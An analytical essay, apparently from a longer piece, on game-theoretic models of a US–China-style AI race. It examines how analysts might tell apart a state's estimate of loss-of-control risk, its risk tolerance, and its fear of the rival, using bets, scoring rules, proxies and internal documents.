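The right-hand side is another way of writing the acceptance threshold p*. If catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. State A's threshold of 5 percent means it considers catastrophe 19 times as bad as winning is good (D = 19W). State B's threshold of 50 percent means it considers catastrophe as bad as winning is good (D = W).

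If the rival races, the state's expected payoff includes −pD whether it races or holds back, because the catastrophe would ruin it either way. Racing is then better by (1 − p)W, which is positive for any p below 100 percent, so the state races however bad it thinks catastrophe would be.

A state whose estimate is below its threshold therefore races whatever its rival does. If both states have estimates below their thresholds, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing even though both would prefer that neither did. If both have estimates above their thresholds, they are in a stag hunt. Each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

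The post gives both sides the same estimate of the danger, but the table works equally well if each state uses its own. A third government, State E, shares B's estimate of 20 percent and A's threshold of 5 percent, so it thinks the danger is four times what it would accept.

| State | Estimate (p) | Threshold (p*) | Gain from racing if the rival holds back | Gain from racing if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
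| A | 2% | 5% | 0.60W | 0.98W |
| B | 20% | 50% | 0.60W | 0.80W |
| E | 20% | 5% | −3.00W | 0.80W |

E would stop if its rival stopped, because racing against a rival that holds back would leave it worse off by three times the value of winning. But against A or B, which race whatever E does, E races too. Its behaviour then doesn't show its caution, because a state that thinks AI is safe or one that likes to gamble would also race.

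A state's choice to race shows that its estimate is below its threshold only if its rival holds back. If the rival races, every state with an estimate below 100 percent would race too, so the triangle on the square chart grows to fill the whole square.

Even a perfect measure of how eagerly a state races would not reveal its estimate p or its threshold p*. A government with more to gain from racing should spend more on it, but A and B gain the same amount, 0.60W, from racing against a rival that holds back. In this model, that gain always equals W × (1 − p ÷ p*), so an analyst could work out only the ratio of p to p*, which is two fifths for both states.

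The threshold also helps interpret public arguments about the race. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety proposals, who argues that restraint cannot work unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". But 50 percent is the cutoff only for someone who, like State B, thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good, so the claim depends on how someone values those outcomes as well as on how dangerous AI is. Ash mainly worries about how bad it would be to lose to a rival, which affects a state's choice when the rival races but is not part of the cutoff.

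### Fear of the rival

State E races because it expects its rival to race. This is a third explanation, alongside a low estimate of the danger and a high tolerance for it. Like p, this expectation is a belief, but it is about the rival's conduct rather than the technology. A government could think AI is very dangerous and be unwilling to accept even a small risk of catastrophe, yet still race because it expects its rival to.

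How much fear this takes depends on the other two quantities. Suppose a state is unsure what its rival will do. In the model above, it holds back only if the probability that the rival also holds back is greater than:

(1 − p)W ÷ pD

For State E this is 0.8 ÷ 3.8, or 21 percent, so E will risk restraint unless it is nearly four-fifths sure that its rival will race. A state with the same threshold of 5 percent but an estimate of 6 percent would need to be 82 percent sure of its rival's restraint to restrain itself. If both states race, E must be deeply suspicious of its rival, but the other state may have only ordinary doubts. An analyst who sees them racing but does not know their estimates cannot tell how much either distrusts its rival.

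Other models produce the same third explanation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country does it, both bear a shared cost. If that cost is smaller than the expected advantage from accelerating alone, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is larger, joint restraint is also stable. In every version of the game in the paper, a country that believes its rival will accelerate wants to do so too. The shared cost is a single number that combines how likely a disaster is with how bad it would be, so A's reason for racing cannot be distinguished from B's in this model.

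*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 percent chance that, if it stops, China will go ahead, ending in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the government regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it builds, because building carries the smaller chance of the worst outcome. An extremely cautious government would make the same choice, but to an outside observer it looks like a gamble, because the government has knowingly accepted a 10 percent chance of human extinction.

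The example assumes that defeat is as bad as extinction. If the whole 20 percent were a risk of Chinese dominance, and the government thought dominance half as bad as extinction, stopping would be exactly as bad as building. If the government thought dominance less bad than that, stopping would be better. Explaining the choice to race by fear therefore also involves a judgement about how bad defeat would be. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint and would race only out of distrust.

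Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, of a report on tamper-resistant AI chips, put several of these unknowns into one condition. They give mutual restraint a utility of 1, and both defeat and catastrophe a utility of 0. A state that has agreed to restraint keeps to the agreement if:

value of winning × (1 − p) × chance of winning after breaking the agreement first < 1

Suppose a state values winning at 1.5, puts the danger at 10 percent and thinks that cheating would give it an 80 percent chance of winning. Multiplying the value of winning by the chance of avoiding the danger and the chance of winning gives 1.08, which is above 1, so the state cheats. Another state values winning at 2, puts the danger at 40 percent and thinks that cheating would give it a 90 percent chance of winning. Its product is also 1.08, so it cheats too. The second state puts the danger four times as high as the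 first, but it values winning more and is more confident that it will win. Someone who catches both states cheating learns only that each product is above 1.

Aarne and Petrie write that an agreement in this model is stable, whatever the odds of winning, if the danger p exceeds 1 ÷ (value of winning), but their own condition implies that p must exceed 1 minus that fraction. If winning is worth 3, p must be above 67 percent, not 33. They also concede that a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, so giving both outcomes a value of 0 makes defeat look too bad.

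A state's choice also depends on its position in the race. In one situation Roussel and colleagues describe, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. Two governments with identical estimates and values could make these opposite choices because one is ahead, and an analyst would then be wrong to conclude that the leader was more cautious.

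Some experimental evidence suggests that competition can matter more than risk attitude. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on a race game of at least five rounds in which participants could choose unsafe development to gain speed. Participants' risk preferences, measured separately, did not significantly predict unsafe choices. Unsafe behaviour also did not differ significantly between games with a maximum private risk of 60 percent and games with a maximum of 90 percent. The paper attributes the unsafe behaviour to fear of falling behind, responses to the opponent and early habits that persisted.

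This suggests that players who are not fond of risk can still race recklessly, as State E does. Risk attitude may still affect real races, because the study could have missed an effect that exists, and its players were individuals in a game, with nothing like a country's survival at stake.

### The suicide region

State E's aversion to catastrophe has no effect once its rival races. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory of the race on this point. Two risk-neutral states are each deciding whether to deploy AGI first. Deployment costs I, and a safe AGI is worth V. In the winner-takes-all version, the state that deploys first, the leader, gets all of V and the follower gets nothing. If the AGI is unsafe, both suffer a loss of D. Writing p for the probability that it is unsafe:

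Value of leading = (1 − p)V − pD − I

Value of following = −pD

A state deploys as soon as leading is better than following. The term −pD is on both sides and cancels out, which leaves:

V > I ÷ (1 − p)

D no longer appears in the condition for deployment, so a state deploys at the same point whether it regards catastrophe as the end of everything or as a minor setback.

Suppose deployment costs 10 units and p is 20 percent. Each state deploys once V, the value of AGI, exceeds 12.5. If the loss from catastrophe is 1,000, a state with no rival would deploy only if V were at least 262.5, because below that it would expect to lose overall. Between 12.5 and 262.5, both states are ready to deploy even though the leader expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If the loss is 10,000, the upper end rises to 2,512.5 but the lower end stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges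 the region without deterring either state.

If this picture of the race is accurate, we can infer nothing about a state's risk attitude from its choices. States B and E both estimate the danger at 20 percent, and both deploy once the prize reaches 12.5, although E's risk threshold is a tenth of B's. Their estimates hardly matter either. State A, which estimates the danger at 2 percent, deploys at 10.2, and the difference between 10.2 and 12.5 has no practical effect when the prize is worth hundreds of times the cost of deployment.

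The probability estimate still has some effect, however. Tan writes that players deploy as if the risk were not there, which is true of the size of the catastrophe but only roughly true of its probability. An unsafe AGI is worthless to the state that wins with it, so 1 − p stays in the formula. At a p of 99 percent, a state would wait until AGI was worth 1,000. Belief and aversion are both irrelevant to the choice only if the prize is very large compared with the cost and p is not close to 1.

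### Whether holding back reduces the danger

D cancels only if catastrophe is equally likely whether the state deploys or waits. This is true if the rival is certain to deploy and its AGI is just as likely to be unsafe. If either condition fails, D no longer cancels, and the state's choice can again depend on how much it fears catastrophe.

Tan acknowledges the first exception. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the leading state can ignore the competition and deploy only when it expects to gain overall. In the example, its cutoff rises from 12.5 to 262.5. Tan's disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is also about the rival. Abraham and colleagues model a choice before the race begins, when each country might still persuade the other to hold back, and find that a large enough shared loss makes restraint stable. Tan models a race already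 under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. Which model applies to a real government depends on whether that government thinks its rival's decision is still open.

The second exception arises when a state thinks its rival is more careless than it is. The state then has an extra reason to build AGI first, equal to D multiplied by the difference between the risk from its rival's AGI and the risk from its own. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and cites the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI as having justified racing this way. Suppose a state puts the risk from its own AGI at 20 percent and the risk from its rival's at 25 percent. The premium is 0.05W for State B and 0.95W for State E, which thinks catastrophe 19 times as bad. In this case, greater fear of catastrophe makes a state keener to race, so an analyst who takes racing as a sign of risk tolerance could mistake the more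 fearful state for the more risk-tolerant one.

Joining a race may also make it more dangerous. The forum model rules this out by assuming that only the winner's AI matters. In the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author notes that if a loser's uncontrolled AI could also cause a catastrophe, holding back would be the only stable outcome at high enough levels of risk. A small increase in danger can be enough to deter a cautious state. Suppose State E faces a 20 percent risk if its rival races alone. In the forum model, it joins only if the total risk would then be below about 24 percent. State B, with the same estimate, would join at any total risk short of certain catastrophe, so above E's threshold the choice to race distinguishes B from E.

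Gan's model suggests that the increase could be much larger than four points. When one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two slow down from 50 percent of their computing power to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Gan stresses that this fall is small, since the same cut by all three labs would bring the probability down to 6 percent. But the cancellation requires one lab's cut to have no effect, and here it lowers the probability by 18 points. The effect is this large partly because Gan assumes that each lab's own research contributes a third of the danger. A state that believed instead that the first superintelligence would immediately prevent all others would not have this reason to hold back.

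The cancellation fails for a different reason in the model of Roussel and colleagues, where a state that pauses can still finish first with a safe AI. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk even when the rival races, so a state will pause against a racing rival if it thinks catastrophe would be bad enough. In the forum model, a state that holds back against a racing rival always loses, so it will not hold back however bad it thinks catastrophe would be.

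The cancellation is also weak because it treats deployment as a single decision, while real developers can watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is ahead of it. A disaster ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is stable but lasting restraint is not. If the risk is moderate, racing and keeping pace with safety research are both stable. If the risk is high, permanent racing is no longer stable.

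The boundaries between these cases depend on how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability (α), how fast it shrinks as the rival's capability grows (β), and the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed (g). The lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, racing is the only stable one of the two patterns when the disaster rate is below 0.5 per unit of time, and it is no longer stable when the rate is above 1.

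Above the upper boundary, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. This would be pointless in Tan's model, because the rival would deploy anyway, but here the leading firm determines how far AI is ahead of safety research. Both firms are safe while the leader waits for its rival to catch up. Even a purely selfish firm therefore has a reason to slow down, as long as its own speed affects the shared danger.

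In the middle case, two pairs of firms could face the same risk, estimate it identically and value every outcome the same way, yet one pair could race while the other keeps to a safe pace. The pairs would differ only in what each firm expects the other to do. An analyst who sees only that firms race may therefore be unable to tell why, and a difference in behaviour need not reflect a difference in estimates or risk attitudes. Fudenberg and Koh model profit-maximizing firms, but they think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

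*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models those two countries directly. In the simplest version, each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes makes matters worse. But cooperation can become possible when the model includes existential risks that accumulate over time. The suicide region can therefore arise under particular assumptions about the rival and the technology, but it is not a general property of races with a shared danger.

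The historical record does not show that the world is in the situation the model describes. Tan argues that the model is consistent with events in 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China accelerated even as researchers warned of catastrophe. But that acceleration fits several explanations equally well. State A would have accelerated because it doubted the warnings, State B because it believed them and accepted the risk, and State E because it expected its rival to press on.

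## Gathering observations that tell the explanations apart

To learn why a government races, an analyst needs observations that would differ among three cases: State A thinks the danger is small, State B thinks it is large but accepts it, and State E races only because its rival does. The classic way to separate beliefs from values is to study bets. This method fails when the bet is on human extinction, but the reasons it fails show what a better method must do.

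### Inferring beliefs from bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed that we measure the strength of a belief by the odds at which its holder would bet on it. Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, sets out the procedure. Choose a good outcome and a bad one, then find a middle outcome that the person likes exactly as much as a bet that gives the good outcome if the event happens and the bad one if it doesn't. Then:

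Probability of the event = (utility of middle − utility of bad) ÷ (utility of good − utility of bad)

If someone values every cent equally and would accept 30 cents but no less for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, they put the chance of rain at 30 percent. In the race model, control holding corresponds to rain, and restraint, the middle outcome, corresponds to the 30 cents. If a state had no preference between racing and restraint, anyone who knew its u could therefore work out its probability estimate. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage formalized this idea in a theorem that lists conditions under which a person's choices among bets yield a probability for every event.

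For people who weight probabilities as Buchak describes, Ramsey's formula gives the weight they put on an event's probability instead of the probability itself. To correct this, Neth looks for an event whose probability can be inferred from the bettor's choices. If they don't care whether they win a prize when the event happens or when it doesn't, they must think the two equally likely. The price they would pay for a bet on that event then shows how much weight they give to a probability of one half, and fair lotteries can do the same for other probabilities. Someone who would pay only 10 cents for a dollar ticket on a fair coin, and the same for a dollar ticket on rain, must think the probability of rain is one half.

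### When the value of the prize depends on the event

All of this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the bettor whatever happens. When it isn't, economists call the bettor's utility state-dependent. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains the problem with a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife faces an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and someone offers him bets on the result to find out how likely he thinks she is to survive. He thinks her chances are even. But he would enjoy money only half as much if she died, so he prefers bets that pay if she lives. Someone using Savage's method would conclude from his choices that he puts her chance of survival at two thirds.

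Observing more bets would not separate Mr. Smith's probability estimates from how much he values money in each outcome, because his choices depend on the two multiplied together. A man who thought his wife had a two-thirds chance of surviving and valued money equally in both cases would make the same bets. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) quotes Savage's reply to Aumann. Savage called the problem serious but was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

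The error can be very large. In Tsakas's example, a woman's husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, her indifference implies that she gives him a 90 percent chance of recovery, but if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, it implies a 10 percent chance.

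Extinction is the extreme case, and Baccelli's "devastated husband" comes closest to it. If his wife died, nothing would matter to him, so he would not give up a cent for a bet that pays on her death. Someone using Savage's method would conclude that he thinks her death is impossible. Similarly, a ticket that pays out if humanity dies is worthless to everyone, because nobody could collect. State A and State B would both refuse to pay for it, although B thinks the disaster is ten times as likely. Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015) note in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand* that an investor's trades likewise cannot reveal the probability of a situation in which no asset pays anything.

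Economists have tried two main ways around the problem. In one, Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event themselves, such as an archer betting on whether he will hit a target. A government can likewise make loss of control less likely by paying for safety research. But its spending depends on how well it expects the research to work, as well as on how likely and how bad it thinks disaster is.

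*On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) instead adds choices under hypothetical probabilities. If Mr. Smith says what he would choose if his wife's chances were 90 percent, his own estimate does not affect his answer, and the analyst can work out how much he values money in each case. In an AI race, the analyst could ask whether a government would still race if the danger were 1 percent, 5 percent or 20 percent. State A would say yes up to 5 percent and State B up to 50 percent, so honest answers would reveal each state's acceptance threshold directly.

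The drawback, which Baccelli argues any complete solution must have, is that the evidence no longer consists of real choices. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) raises a narrower objection, that the 1983 system relies on an arbitrarily chosen auxiliary probability and so doesn't guarantee a unique answer. A related system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one. Hypothetical questions would also help only partly with the devastated husband. They would show that he ignores bets on his wife's death because money would then mean nothing to him, but his bets would still not reveal how likely he thinks her death is.

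### Betting on the end of the world

Paying the pessimist first gets around the problem of collecting on a bet about the end of the world. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

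The pessimist gains if the world ends and has to repay double if it doesn't. With no other reason to prefer money now, they should accept only if they think the chance of the end is at least one half. But most people do prefer money now. Write r for the yearly rate, after inflation, at which someone would trade later money for present money if the world were sure to survive, and T for the number of years. The lowest probability at which they should accept is:

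p = 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ 2

| r | Bet lasting 13 years | Bet lasting 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

At 5.5 percent, the 13-year bet is attractive to someone who thinks the world is perfectly safe. Caplan himself describes his side as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 percent. A shorter bet is more informative because discounting for impatience compounds over fewer years. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports a second bet, in which Caplan paid $250 for a promise of $500 in 2030, less than four years later. Someone who took the $250 on those terms for the money alone would have to be either very impatient or quite pessimistic.

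They would also have to be short of credit. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's first post how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage also goes unpaid if the world ends. *Doom loans* calculates that doubling the money over ten years is equivalent to a loan at 7.18 percent a year. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a lower rate should do that instead, however frightened they are. The lender also has to worry about default, because the borrower may have spent everything.

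Motives other than money also make bets harder to interpret. Yudkowsky wrote that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part". He had lost two large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he half-jokingly wanted to use Caplan's winning record to help the world survive. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, the pessimist put the chance of doom at about 90 percent if AGI arrives, while the optimist put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. The optimist wanted to raise money for animal welfare, and a comment on the post discussed the bet's value as a public signal.

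A prepaid bet could in principle separate State A from State B. Suppose both are certain to race, and someone offers each of them $100 now for a repayment in ten years if control has held. If neither state discounts future money, A should promise at most $102 and B at most $125. But if A discounted future money at 2 percent a year, it would promise up to $124, almost the same as B. The bet also wouldn't show how much danger either state accepts.

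Interest rates are a large-scale version of the same test. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so a higher risk of extinction should push real interest rates up. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish explain that rapid economic growth should also raise rates, because people who expect to be rich save less. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect powerful AI, but we couldn't tell from the rates alone whether they expect extinction or rapid growth.

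### Asking for the estimate and correcting the answer

The simplest alternative is to ask officials how likely they think loss of control is and, separately, at what probability they would stop. The first question should specify the conditions, since "if both countries race" and "under current policy" can have very different answers. The two answers give p and p*, respectively, if the officials are honest and have thought about the questions.

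Researchers often encourage honesty with a scoring rule, which pays people more the closer their stated probability is to what happens. A common rule deducts a penalty proportional to the square of the error. This makes answers about extinction worse, because an official can collect the payment only if humanity survives, and in that case an answer of zero pays the most. The rule therefore rewards everyone for stating zero, whatever they believe.

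Risk aversion distorts the probabilities people state, even for ordinary events. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) offered students up to $100 under a squared-error rule. Stating 75 percent paid $93.75 if the event happened and $43.75 if it didn't, while stating 50 percent guaranteed $75. Risk-averse people therefore state probabilities closer to 50 percent than they believe. For example, someone who believes the probability is 80 percent and whose utility is the square root of the money should state about 74 percent.

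To correct for the shading, Andersen and his colleagues measured risk attitudes with a separate task. They recruited 140 students at the University of Central Florida in the week before the 2008 presidential election. Each student made 45 choices between lotteries with known probabilities, which revealed their attitude to risk, and stated probabilities for several uncertain events. About half the students faced the squared-error rule and the rest a simpler one. The researchers then estimated risk attitudes and beliefs together, using either expected utility or a theory that, like Buchak's, also lets people weight probabilities.

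| Event | Average stated probability | Corrected, expected utility | Corrected, weighted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The favoured candidate wins outright | 71% | 80% | 93% |
| The winner leads by at least 5 points | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| The winner leads by at least 10 points | 28% | 18% | 5% |

A prediction market at the time put Barack Obama's chance of winning at about 85 percent, so the stated 71 percent was probably too low. But the size of the correction depends heavily on the theory. For the 10-point lead, one version cuts the stated figure by about a third and the other by more than four fifths. In an AI race, the difference between 18 percent and 5 percent could determine whether State E wants to hold back.

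Joint estimation also requires people to make dozens of choices for real money, which a cabinet will not do. It assumes that money is worth the same whoever wins, so it does not account for state-dependent utility. For example, a student who dreaded one result might have valued the winnings differently after it.

### Asking about a proxy

Tsakas's method deals with state-dependent utility by asking about a different event. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial in which half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, and his wife doesn't know which he got. Once she knows whether he has recovered, she no longer cares which he got. Money is then worth the same to her either way, so a scoring rule works normally when she is asked how likely it is that he got the drug.

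The researcher asks her how likely it is that he had the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he stays paralysed. She answers 80 percent and 40 percent. The weighted average of these answers must equal the overall 50 percent chance that he had the drug, so she must give recovery a probability of 25 percent. This is her belief with the drug trial included. Her original estimate, without the trial, is the probability that he recovers if he gets the placebo. He both gets the placebo and recovers in 0.25 × 0.20, or 5 percent, of all cases, and he gets the placebo in 50 percent of all cases, so her original estimate is 10 percent.

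For the method to work, she must have no stake in the proxy once she knows the result, and she must know the proxy's overall odds. The proxy must also be related to his recovery, but some part of it must tell her nothing about his recovery. A researcher who can't find a suitable proxy can build one by mixing real expert predictions with random ones and asking whether a given prediction was real.

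An analyst could try this with AI officials. Suppose an official reads a warning that a serious but survivable loss-of-control accident will happen within five years, and knows that the warning is equally likely to have come from experts or from a random draw. The official says the chance that it came from experts is 60 percent if the accident happens and 48 percent if it doesn't. By the same arithmetic, the official's own estimate of the accident is about 13 percent. Small errors in the answers matter a great deal for rare events. If the second answer had been 49 percent, the estimate would be only 7 percent.

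The official may also care where the warning came from, although the method requires indifference. After an accident, having ignored real experts would be far more embarrassing than having ignored a random draw. The method doesn't help with extinction itself either, because the researcher pays for the answer about whichever result occurs, and after extinction nobody would be left to be paid. An analyst with an estimate for a survivable accident must still judge how much further the official thinks the danger extends.

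### Changing information or payoffs separately

Another approach is to watch how a choice responds when one thing changes. Kubler and Polemarchakis show that an analyst can infer both an investor's beliefs and their attitude to risk from how their purchases change as prices and wealth vary. This doesn't work for every investor. One with log utility, a single risky asset and no other future income always puts the same fraction of their wealth into the asset, whatever they expect it to pay, so an analyst couldn't infer their beliefs from any number of purchases.

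New information can tell the explanations apart for governments when a single observation can't. If A and B both accepted an estimate of 10 percent, A would stop racing but B would not. Payoffs are less helpful because A and B gain the same 0.60W from racing against a rival that holds back. Each would stop for a payment worth more than 60 percent of a victory, so the size of the payment would not tell them apart.

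Making victory less valuable distinguishes A from B slightly better. If catastrophe stays as bad, A stops once winning has lost about 61 percent of its value, while B stops only at 75 percent. An analyst would have to measure the loss quite precisely to use this difference. State E is much easier to identify, because it stops without any payment as soon as it is confident that its rival has stopped.

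Outside a laboratory, information and payoffs tend to change together. An AI system that breaks into secure networks on its own is evidence of danger, but it also shows how powerful the winner of the race could be. If a government speeds up after such an incident, it may have dismissed the danger or raised its estimate of the prize.

A war game can separate the two explanations. The organisers could tell some teams that the danger is 2 percent and others that it is 20 percent, and independently tell them that catastrophe is either as bad as victory is good or 19 times as bad. If they also fix what the rival does, they can see which change affects the players' choices. Assigning the briefings at random would keep the organisers from mistaking the players' own temperaments for the effect of the briefing. However, players may not believe the numbers or feel the stakes. In the race experiment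 described earlier, players did not respond significantly to a higher risk, though this may reflect how people play games more than how governments behave.

### Other dangers and internal documents

Analysts can also look at how a government handles dangers whose probability is undisputed. If its regulators and their critics agree on the chance that a reactor design will fail, the decision to license it reveals something about how much risk the government accepts. Neth similarly uses fair lotteries, where the probabilities are known, to isolate attitudes to risk.

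But a reactor's benefits differ from those of superintelligence, and its failure would not end humanity, so the risk threshold for one need not apply to the other. People who are cautious about one kind of danger can be bold about another. The comparison is most useful when the dangers are similar, so a government's rules for research on pathogens that could start a pandemic should be more informative about its attitude to AI risk than its trade policy is.

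Internal documents can give more direct evidence. An analyst should look for a numerical estimate, a condition under which officials would stop, and any discussion of what they would do if the rival stopped. A memo that puts the danger at 20 percent and recommends racing could come from State B or State E. If it gives no condition for stopping, only its discussion of the rival would show which.

But officials write memos to persuade. A ministry that wants money for data centres has a reason to play down the danger, and an agency that wants to regulate them has a reason to stress it. The head of government may act on a different estimate from either of theirs. The story of Compton's "three in one million" also shows that a number attributed to a decision-maker years later may never have been theirs.

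### Measuring the caution of states and leaders

Political scientists have tried to measure states' attitudes to risk. The best-known index, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, infers them from military alliances. It compares how vulnerable a state is under its actual alliances with how vulnerable it would be under the safest and riskiest alliances it could have chosen. The index treats a state close to its safest position as risk-averse and an exposed one as willing to take risks.

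Weitsman and Shambaugh (2002), in *International Systems, Domestic Structures, and Risk*, applied the index to countries involved in Europe from 1816 to 1992. They found that democracies were more risk-averse, whatever their strategic situation, but that states moving from autocracy to democracy were more willing to take risks than states with stable governments. Someone might conclude that a democracy would accept less danger in an AI race.

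O'Neill's objection to labels without a scale applies to the alliance-based index of risk-taking, and alliances have causes other than a taste for risk. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* argues that states diversify their alliances because they fear that an ally will abandon them. Like the choice to race, the index also doesn't separate risk attitudes from probability estimates. A government may leave itself exposed because it enjoys gambling or because it thinks its neighbours are peaceful, and the index would count both as risk-taking.

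Tests of the theory around the index have also been disappointing. Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman built a game-theoretic model of war and tested it on pairs of European states. Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, reports that when Bennett and Stam compared the major explanations of war, other variables outperformed those from this model. This is a reason not to rely on the index for predictions about a new technology, though it doesn't refute the index.

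Measurements of individuals avoid some of these difficulties. In *Risk preferences in future military leaders*, Bell, Engel and colleagues (2018) gave a cohort of West Point cadets choices from a variety of domains. On average the cadets were risk-averse, and nearly all became army officers. But the choices were hypothetical, and the cadets were students, years away from advising a president. A national decision also passes through a cabinet, a legislature and a bureaucracy, so even a good test of one leader's temperament would be only part of the evidence about p*.

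### Why governments misreport

Governments know that others are trying to infer their views of the risk, and one that wants its rival to slow down gains by overstating the danger. Suppose State A and its rival both estimate the danger at 2 percent and have a threshold of 5 percent. If A persuades the rival that secret tests put the danger at 20 percent, the rival will want to hold back, but only if A also convinces it that A will do the same. A can then race alone, which is the outcome it likes best. If A visibly keeps racing, the rival has a reason to race too and to wonder whether A believes its own warning.

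A government that wants to be paid for restraint gains by sounding reckless. State E would stop without compensation if its rival stopped, but if it can pass for State B, it can demand 0.60W. Claiming that the danger is tiny would also raise the compensation it could demand, since a state that sees little danger gives up more by stopping.

If a government wants both to frighten its rival and to be compensated for restraint, overstating the danger weakens its claim to compensation, because restraint then looks like a small sacrifice. It can avoid this by claiming that the danger is large but that it is willing to accept the risk, as State B is. An analyst should therefore be especially suspicious of a government that sounds like B in public, because A and E can both have reasons to imitate B.

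Statements are more credible when the speaker gives something up by making them. Caplan makes a similar point about individuals when he remarks that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years. A government that puts the danger at 20 percent should be willing to fund safety measures its rival will never see, since those can't work as a bluff. A government that seeks compensation for stopping but admits it would stop without it is probably telling the truth. Even behaviour that requires a sacrifice can have other explanations, though, as Yudkowsky's reasons for betting show.

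The table applies these tests to the three states. Entries that mention a rival that has stopped cover the case where the state is confident of this.

| Observation | State A | State B | State E | What could mislead the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival is racing | Races | Races | Races | Many other combinations of estimate and threshold lead to the same choice |
| The rival has stopped | Keeps racing | Keeps racing | Stops | A state like E may keep racing because it privately doubts that the rival has stopped |
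| The rival has stopped, and the state now estimates the danger at 10% | Stops | Keeps racing | Stays stopped | The same news may have raised the value of winning |
| The rival has stopped, and winning loses 70% of its value | Stops | Keeps racing | Stays stopped | The analyst may misjudge how much value has been lost |
| The rival has stopped and offers a payment worth half a victory | Refuses | Refuses | Needs no payment | E may pretend to need more |
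| Candid internal estimate of the danger | 2% | 20% | 20% | The estimate may belong to one agency |
| Candid answer about the highest acceptable danger | 5% | 50% | 5% | Officials may choose differently when the decision is real |
| Public warning that the danger is 20% | A bluff to slow the rival | Sincere | Sincere | The words are the same in all three cases |
| Public demand for payment in return for restraint | Sincere | Sincere | A bluff | A and B may also exaggerate their price |

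## When evidence changes a state's choice

If a government races because it underrates the danger, evidence may change its choice. That depends on how strong the evidence is and how far the government's estimate of the risk lies below the level at which it would stop racing. A government that is confident the risk is low can therefore be much harder to persuade than one that sees a higher risk and accepts it.

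### How strong the evidence must be

A state that sees new evidence should multiply its odds that the danger is real by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Suppose an AI system has a 60 percent chance of failing a safety test if racing would end in loss of control, and a 20 percent chance otherwise. A failed test then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a state that sees one should triple its odds.

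A racing state stops once its odds reach the odds of its acceptance threshold. The evidence it needs is therefore:

Likelihood ratio needed = odds of p* ÷ odds of p

State A's estimate of 2 percent is odds of 1 to 49, and its threshold of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. To reach the threshold, evidence must multiply A's odds by 49 ÷ 19, or about 2.6. State B's estimate of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4 and its threshold is even odds, so evidence must multiply its odds by 4. After one failed test, A puts the danger at 5.8 percent and stops, while B puts it at 43 percent and carries on. This assumes that the rival is holding back. Against a racing rival, a state may keep going even when its estimate exceeds its threshold, as State E does.

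State C complicates the pattern so far, in which evidence changes the choices of states that underrate the danger but not those of gamblers. It has the same 5 percent threshold as State A and puts the danger at 0.01 percent. Like A, it races because it thinks the danger is small.

| State | Estimate (p) | Threshold (p*) | Likelihood ratio needed | Estimate after evidence of strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
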